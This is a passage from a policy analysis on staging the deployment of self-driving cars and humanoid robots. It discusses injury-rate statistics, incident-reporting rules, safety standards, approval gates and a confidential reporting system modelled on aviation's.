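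Suppose a company wants to drive a million miles a week, with each mile replacing one that a person would have driven. At the IIHS injury rates, a six-month delay means about 31 more injury crashes if the company's cars are as safe as Waymo's. But if they crash twice as often as human drivers, starting at once causes about 39 more during those six months. A regulator can't tell which to expect if it knows only that the company has driven 50,000 miles without a crash.

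Starting with a fleet a tenth of the size would help the regulator find out whether the system is safe. The fleet would drive 2.6 million miles over six months, and the regulator could let it expand if it had two or fewer injury crashes. A system as safe as Waymo's would pass about 96% of the time, and one twice as dangerous as human drivers would pass about 2% of the time. The dangerous system would cause about four extra injury crashes instead of 39. If the cars were safe, however, the smaller fleet would prevent only about three crashes instead of 31. The regulator could reduce that loss by allowing several smaller increases as results came in, instead of waiting six months to make one decision.

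The case for moving faster is strongest where a company already has a long record, as Waymo does on city streets in Phoenix. It is much weaker for Waymo's freeway service, and weaker still for a company that publishes no mileage, because nobody outside the company can check whether delaying its service would lead to more deaths or fewer.

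## Deploying general-purpose robots in stages

General-purpose robots have begun to move from fenced-off workplaces into shops, public places and homes, but their makers publish too little for outsiders to calculate how often they hurt people. The California DMV had a list of the companies testing self-driving cars on the state's roads. No regulator appears to keep a similar list for robots, so outsiders can only guess how many are in use.

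### How many robots there are, and where

Most available counts cover humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares this with another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. According to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), a third firm, IDC, put China's shipments at more than 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total, which implies about 24,400 worldwide. An injury rate based on the lowest of these counts would be over 50% higher than one based on the highest.

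Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). By comparison, factories use more than five million industrial robots (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026), most of which stay in one place and do one job.

Many of the humanoids that companies ship do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. This is one executive's guess, and the 20,000 looks high because MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that China made 12,800 humanoids that year, about 90% of the world total.

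More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and producing training data, according to Counterpoint. About 19% were for service and guidance, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. These figures suggest that Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026), a news agency story, is wrong to say that most humanoids work in confined industrial spaces. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places, where a robot may stand next to children and other untrained people.

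Agility Robotics is the best-documented Western company because it had to disclose its finances to go public. Its Digit humanoids had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, and it planned to have about 800 of its newest model in use in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Three Digits at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO have moved over 100,000 plastic bins since 2024. But Nexithon Technologies found that nobody publishes the hours per robot or the share of tasks that need a person's help. Agility and one customer, the parts maker Schaeffler, even disagree about how many Digits are in Schaeffler's US plants, with Agility counting eight and Schaeffler three.

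Agility's co-founder told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that its robots handle materials "alongside human coworkers" (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). But models before the Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The 65,000 hours are therefore weak evidence about how safely a Digit works within reach of a person. Agility designed the Digit 5 to work without barriers, but had built only about ten by November.

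### Robots that people operate remotely

The robotics company 1X is going straight to homes with its humanoid, NEO. According to Merritt (2026), NEO costs $20,000 or $499 a month and can do simple chores such as unloading a dishwasher and watering plants. 1X planned to deliver the first robots by December 2026, but OODA Loop notes that the company had not specified which functions would need human help. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that people will partly control the first robots remotely and the AI will learn from these sessions.

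A remote operator resembles a test driver in some ways, but sees the room only through the robot's cameras. If NEO works in a home for a month without hurting anyone, or drops a pan on someone's foot, the software, the operator or both could be responsible. 1X has not published how many hours its robots spend in each mode, so nobody outside the company can judge the software separately.

### Documented incidents

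Most public accounts of humanoids hurting people come from videos and news stories. At a public show in China, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the kick as an accident during a martial-arts display and says the episode ended happily. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) asks who was to blame. *Un robot humanoïde accusé d'agression sexuelle sur une adolescente* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that police in Cologne were investigating an alleged sexual assault on a teenager involving a humanoid in October 2026. In either case, an investigator would need to know whether a person was controlling the robot.

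Delivery robots do only one job, but they share pavements with the public. An Arizona State University employee has sued over injuries that she says a food delivery robot caused in 2023, according to *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026). There is a campus police report on the incident. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, also mentions a New Jersey man who says a robot hit him while he was cycling. No court has yet tested these allegations.

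Factory robots have a longer record. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, begins the history with an accident at a Ford factory in Michigan in January 1979, in which a robot killed a worker. Three later cases come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator:

- In 2017, a worker entered a robot's enclosure to adjust guide rails, and the robot pinned the worker against a conveyor (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*).
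- In 2018, a worker who had fixed a sensor watched the robots complete two cycles safely, stepped closer during the third and died when one struck the worker's head (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*).
- In 2019, a worker went inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the safety door, and a robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines (The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*).

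In all three cases, the worker had gone inside the barrier to fix or adjust something. The cases show how little protection remains once someone is within a powerful robot's reach, though three are too few to show how common such cases are. A humanoid that works without barriers routinely has people within reach, so it has to rely instead on detecting people and limiting its own speed and force.

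### What companies already have to report

Several existing rules cover some robot injuries.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety rules | Employers | A worker dies, enters hospital as an in-patient, has an amputation or loses an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | Yes |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information suggesting a defect that could be a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | Yes |
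| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturers of consumer products | An accident that causes death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay | Since December 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machinery | Reason to believe that a machine presents a risk | Immediately | From January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health or property | 15 days, or 10 for a death | From August 2028 for AI built into products |

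The AI Act was originally due to apply these duties to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them by a year. The lawmakers also meant to leave AI in machinery mostly to the Machinery Regulation, so many robot makers may never have to file an incident report under the AI Act.

A hypothetical accident shows the gaps in the US reporting rules. Suppose a humanoid drops a box and breaks someone's toe. If this happens in a shop and the victim works there, the employer usually has to log the injury, but doesn't have to notify OSHA promptly unless the worker is admitted to hospital. If the victim is a customer, the workplace rules don't apply. The robot probably isn't a consumer product either, because its maker sells it to businesses, so possibly nobody has to report the accident. If it happens in a home, the manufacturer must decide whether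 the broken toe points to a defect or serious risk that it has to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which generally can't publish such reports freely.

None of these rules requires reports to include how many hours robots worked, so a regulator couldn't calculate an injury rate from the reports, just as NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from its own.

Unlike the US car rules, the EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to trace which versions of safety software a machine has received, for five years after each upload, and to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. But manufacturers have to show these records only to an authority that gives reasons for asking, and only to prove that the machine meets the rules, so researchers and injured people get no access.

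### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The first part covers the robot, and the second covers the whole installation, including tools, workpieces and barriers. The new edition includes earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body when it shares space with people. It treats safe collaboration as a property of the whole application, since an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

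The standard is a poor fit for legged humanoids. A conventional robot arm can usually stop and lose power without falling over, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance. Cutting its power may drop its full weight, and whatever it is carrying, on the person the stop was meant to protect. A separate draft, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. According to Claims Journal, the Digit 5 can stop or sit down when someone comes close. Legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones, so a developer that doesn't need legs has a good safety reason to use wheels.

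Neither document is a reporting system, so a manufacturer can meet a standard before the first sale and still learn nothing from the injuries that follow. Another limitation is that ISO 10218 is about industrial settings, whereas a home may contain stairs, pets, toddlers and visitors who don't know what the robot can do.

### What driving does not prepare regulators for

Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because both do one task in the same places, police record human crashes, and governments estimate human mileage. For housework, nobody counts how often people drop plates or spill hot soup on someone, or how many hours they spend carrying dishes and hot food. Workplace injury statistics are the nearest substitute, but they count injuries to workers from all causes rather than injuries that workers cause to others.

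Much of the independent evidence about self-driving cars also came from public streets. Bus cameras in Austin, for example, recorded violations that crash reports would have missed. A robot in a living room may be recorded only by its own camera, and the only person who sees an incident may be a child or someone with dementia.

When a car touches a person, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but a care robot has to touch people to help them. A regulator that counted every contact as a crash would have trouble finding the few that matter among thousands of harmless ones, while counting only injuries would miss a robot that keeps gripping people's arms slightly too hard.

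A robot's hazards also change as it learns new tasks. A self-driving car in a new city may meet new situations, but it is still driving. A robot that has safely folded laundry for a year poses a different kind of danger once it learns to use a stove, even if its body is the same. Its laundry record shows little about whether it will leave a burner on.

### Hours, tasks or time near people

No single unit suits every robot, so the choice of unit can decide which robot looks safer. Suppose two hypothetical fleets each have three injuries in 10,000 operating hours.

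| | Warehouse fleet | Home fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tasks | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours with a person within reach | 500 | 6,000 |
| Injuries | 3 | 3 |
| Injuries per 10,000 operating hours | 3 | 3 |
| Injuries per 100,000 tasks | 0.6 | 15 |
| Injuries per 1,000 hours near people | 6 | 0.5 |

The fleets are equally safe per operating hour, but the warehouse fleet is 25 times safer per task and the home fleet is 12 times safer per hour spent near people.

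Injury rates are best measured mainly per hour spent near people, because a robot alone in a room can hardly hurt anyone directly. These hours are harder to measure than operating hours, since the robot's own sensors would have to detect when someone is within, say, two metres. A robot that fails to detect people would record too few of these hours, but this would at least overstate its injury rate. Operating hours still matter for fires, floods and other harm that can develop while nobody is nearby.

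Tasks are the best unit for judging a new skill. In a factory trial described by Nexithon Technologies, a G2 robot in China completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour shift without an error. By the 3/m bound, its error rate was probably below one in 760, so it could still average up to three errors a shift. That may be fine for sorting parts but not for handing out medicine.

Counting injuries per task rather than per hour also prevents slow robots from looking safer than they are. MERICS cites the founder of the humanoid maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. A robot that works half as fast as a person needs twice as many hours for the same task, so if it causes as many injuries per hour, it causes twice as many per task.

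### A reporting scheme based on the lessons from cars

A regulator could avoid some of the trouble with self-driving records by settling seven things before robots become common.

| Rule for robots | Finding about cars |
|---|---|
| Define events once and keep the definitions fixed | Apple's distance between reported disengagements grew more than 6,000-fold when it changed what it counted |
| Require exposure data from every company | IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo |
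| Record remote help and takeovers separately | Tesla's narratives revealed that remote drivers had been in control in two crashes |
| Report failures that harm nobody | Waymo's school-bus and work-zone violations involved no collisions |
| Record the software version and skills in use | Waymo publishes no mileage by version, so a bad release could disappear in the total |
| Give independent investigators access to logs | Cruise's first written report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
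| Make every expansion reversible | In 2023 the California DMV could formally only suspend or revoke Cruise's permit |

The regulator could start with four events: an injury that needs more than first aid, an unplanned contact above a set force, a fall or dropped load within two metres of a person, and a failure to stop when told to. A machine can detect most of these without anyone deciding whether safety "required" an intervention. If the regulator later needs a new definition, companies should report under both the old and new definitions for a year so that analysts can link the two series.

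Companies would submit monthly totals of operating hours, hours near people and tasks by broad type. They would break down each total by software version, type of place and mode of control (autonomous operation, remote advice or direct remote control). Separating the modes would help with NEO, whose early hours will mix control by software and by human operators. The regulator shouldn't set a target for the number of takeovers, because that would give operators the same bad reason to avoid taking over that test drivers had.

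Harmless failures need less detailed reporting because there will be so many. A company could count them automatically and write full accounts of only a random sample, plus any that involve a child or a hazard such as heat, blades or medicine. The sample should be random because a company that picked its own examples would probably choose the most flattering ones.

After a serious injury, an outside investigator should receive the original recordings, including any remote operator's commands, within a few days. Shelton told senators that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that let someone take it over remotely. Shelton's company competes with Chinese makers, but the possibility of a remote takeover is a good reason to keep logs that show who was in control and are hard for an intruder to alter.

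The stages would be based on who is at risk. Robots would work first behind barriers, then among trained workers, then among the public with staff present, and finally in homes. California similarly uses permits to remove the driver in stages, but a robot regulator should also require approval for large increases in fleet size and for new hazardous skills. If something goes wrong, the regulator could suspend one skill, one software version or work in one type of place. For example, if a robot spilled boiling water, the regulator could suspend that skill and let the robot keep folding laundry.

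No agency has clear authority to run all this, but large customers could begin without one. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO has agreements with three humanoid makers, including one with Apptronik for up to 1,000 robots over four years if trials succeed. GXO could require all three makers to count the same events and hours. That would help it choose a supplier, but the public would benefit only if GXO published the results.

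### Working through one gate

Suppose a company wants to move its robots from a trial among trained workers to a much larger one. The regulator asks it to show a rate below one injury per 100,000 hours, counting any injury that needs more than first aid. By the 3/m bound, the company needs about 300,000 hours without an injury. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to reach that total.

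The limit isn't especially strict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that US private employers recorded 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023, or about 1.2 per 100,000 hours worked. A worker who spent every shift beside a robot that barely met the limit could face nearly twice the usual risk.

Requiring a perfect record would also fail many good robots. If a robot's true rate is one injury per million hours, a tenth of the limit, there is still a 26% chance of at least one injury in 300,000 hours. The regulator can fail fewer good robots by allowing one or two injuries and requiring more hours.

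| Injuries allowed | Hours needed | Days for 100 robots | Chance that the ten-times-better fleet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 375 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 593 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 787 | 97% |

In each row, a fleet exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The regulator has to choose the row in advance, because planning for no injuries and then moving to the second row when one happens raises that chance to about 8%.

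Agility's 65,000 hours are a little over a fifth of the 300,000, and that total includes time behind barriers. With 800 robots working eight hours a day, it could collect 300,000 hours in 47 days. But a larger fleet does more harm before anyone can react. Suppose the robots injure people at ten times the limit, and investigators need two weeks after the first injury to recognize the problem. In those two weeks, 100 robots would injure about one more person, and 800 would injure about nine. The slower trial is therefore safer, though it delays any benefits.

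The wait is much longer if the limit applies to hours near people. If someone is within reach for one hour in ten, 100 robots need 3,750 days, or more than ten years. The regulator could accept a weaker limit at first, or the company could run the trial where trained workers are nearby most of the time. The company shouldn't make up the missing hours by running robots behind barriers.

Software updates add to the difficulty. With a new release every 30 days, 100 robots accumulate only 24,000 hours on each release, and an injury-free record over that time can't rule out a rate of 12 injuries per 100,000 hours. The company would need other evidence, such as repeated tests of old failures, to justify counting hours from earlier releases.

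A staged deployment cannot realistically measure the risk of death. The US had 3.5 fatal work injuries per 100,000 full-time workers in 2023. To show a rate below that, a company would need about 171 million hours without a death, which would take 800 robots 73 years. Regulators will therefore have to prevent deaths mainly by limiting robots' weight, speed and force and the objects they may handle.

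Companies can expand much faster than they can collect this evidence. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, took about four months to set up its first workstation at a factory but one to two weeks to copy it, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Without a gate, a company could have hundreds of copies running before the first 100 robots had produced much safety evidence.

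### Proposals that take a different route

Shelton also wants robots to start in controlled places, and told senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". But Shelton prefers industry-led standards, because companies know their machines best and standards can adapt faster than laws. The record of self-driving cars is less encouraging about letting companies decide what data to publish, since most never voluntarily published their mileage.

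Agility's chief business officer argues that robots will reach homes by way of industry, whereas 1X is relying on remote operators so that it can start in homes early. Waymo's trouble on freeways showed that starting in easier places has limits, and experience in warehouses may not prepare a robot well for a toddler on the kitchen floor. 1X will learn about homes sooner, but families will bear the risk while it learns.

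Hospitals may need their own gates. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports on a plan that covers weaknesses in the robot's AI models, cyberattacks, safety checks while the robot is running, and patient safety throughout its use. This is broader than a limit on injuries per hour, which would not reveal that an intruder could take control. The two could be combined, with technical checks before each stage and injury data collected during it.

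### Objections to the scheme

Small companies would struggle to pass the gate, because one with ten robots would need more than ten years to collect 300,000 hours. But ten robots can't do much harm in total. Even at one injury per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit, they would injure about three people a year. A regulator could let very small fleets operate under basic safety rules and apply the gate only when a company wants to expand its fleet. Companies using the same robot and software could also pool their hours.

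The paperwork need not be heavy if robots count their own hours and events, and companies describe only a sample of the harmless failures.

Privacy is a more serious objection in homes. A log of when someone is within two metres of a robot also shows when people are at home, and video could show them undressed or ill. NEO's owners can authorize remote sessions, blur people in the operator's view and set no-go zones, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*. These controls are valuable, but blurring could make it harder for an operator to notice a child reaching for a hot pan, or for an investigator to see what happened.

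Most of the scheme doesn't need video. The robot could count its own hours and events and send only monthly totals, with no address. It could encrypt its recordings and delete them after a few weeks unless there was a serious injury. The injured person should then be able to release the recording to an investigator, even if the robot's owner objects, because guests, cleaners and children never agreed to the owner's contract. Some injuries would still go unexplained, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for not filming every household for a regulator.

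Companies will also object that the data reveal trade secrets. They have a point about tasks per hour, which competitors and customers could use to judge how productive a robot is. The regulator could receive that figure and publish only injuries, hours near people and broad types of task. Software versions can have arbitrary labels that reveal nothing about the code. Hiding how a robot hurt someone is harder to justify, as was hiding Tesla's crash narratives.

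The scheme could also penalise companies for reporting fully. If one company reports 500 dropped objects and another reports 20, journalists will probably call the first less safe, even if the second missed most of its own. The regulator could publish harmless failures only as industry totals and use each company's figures to look for defects. It should reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that hide or misdescribe events, which is what Cruise was penalised for, and it could audit a few robots from each fleet to find events the companies didn't report.

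### Confidential reports, as in aviation

Some problems will never appear in a company's data. A remote operator may be too tired to work safely, or an engineer may know that a manager delayed a fix. Aviation has collected such information since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report unsafe events. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, and removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

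People who report also get some protection. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain other conditions. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots may tell NASA things they would not tell the FAA, because NASA can't fine anyone.

A similar system for robots could take reports from warehouse workers, remote operators, engineers, carers and people with a robot at home. It would be especially useful for remote operators, who see many failures and may risk their jobs by talking about them. It couldn't replace mandatory reports, because voluntary reports cover an unknown share of events and so can't be used to calculate a rate. Reporting an injury confidentially should not protect a company from a penalty for concealing it.

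Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only three Digits were working at GXO's warehouse. If a worker there reported that one had dropped a bin, removing the worker's name would do little to hide who wrote the report. While fleets are this small, the organization running the reporting system would have to combine similar reports from several companies, or wait some months before publishing them. The organization could privately warn the manufacturers about any danger that couldn't wait.
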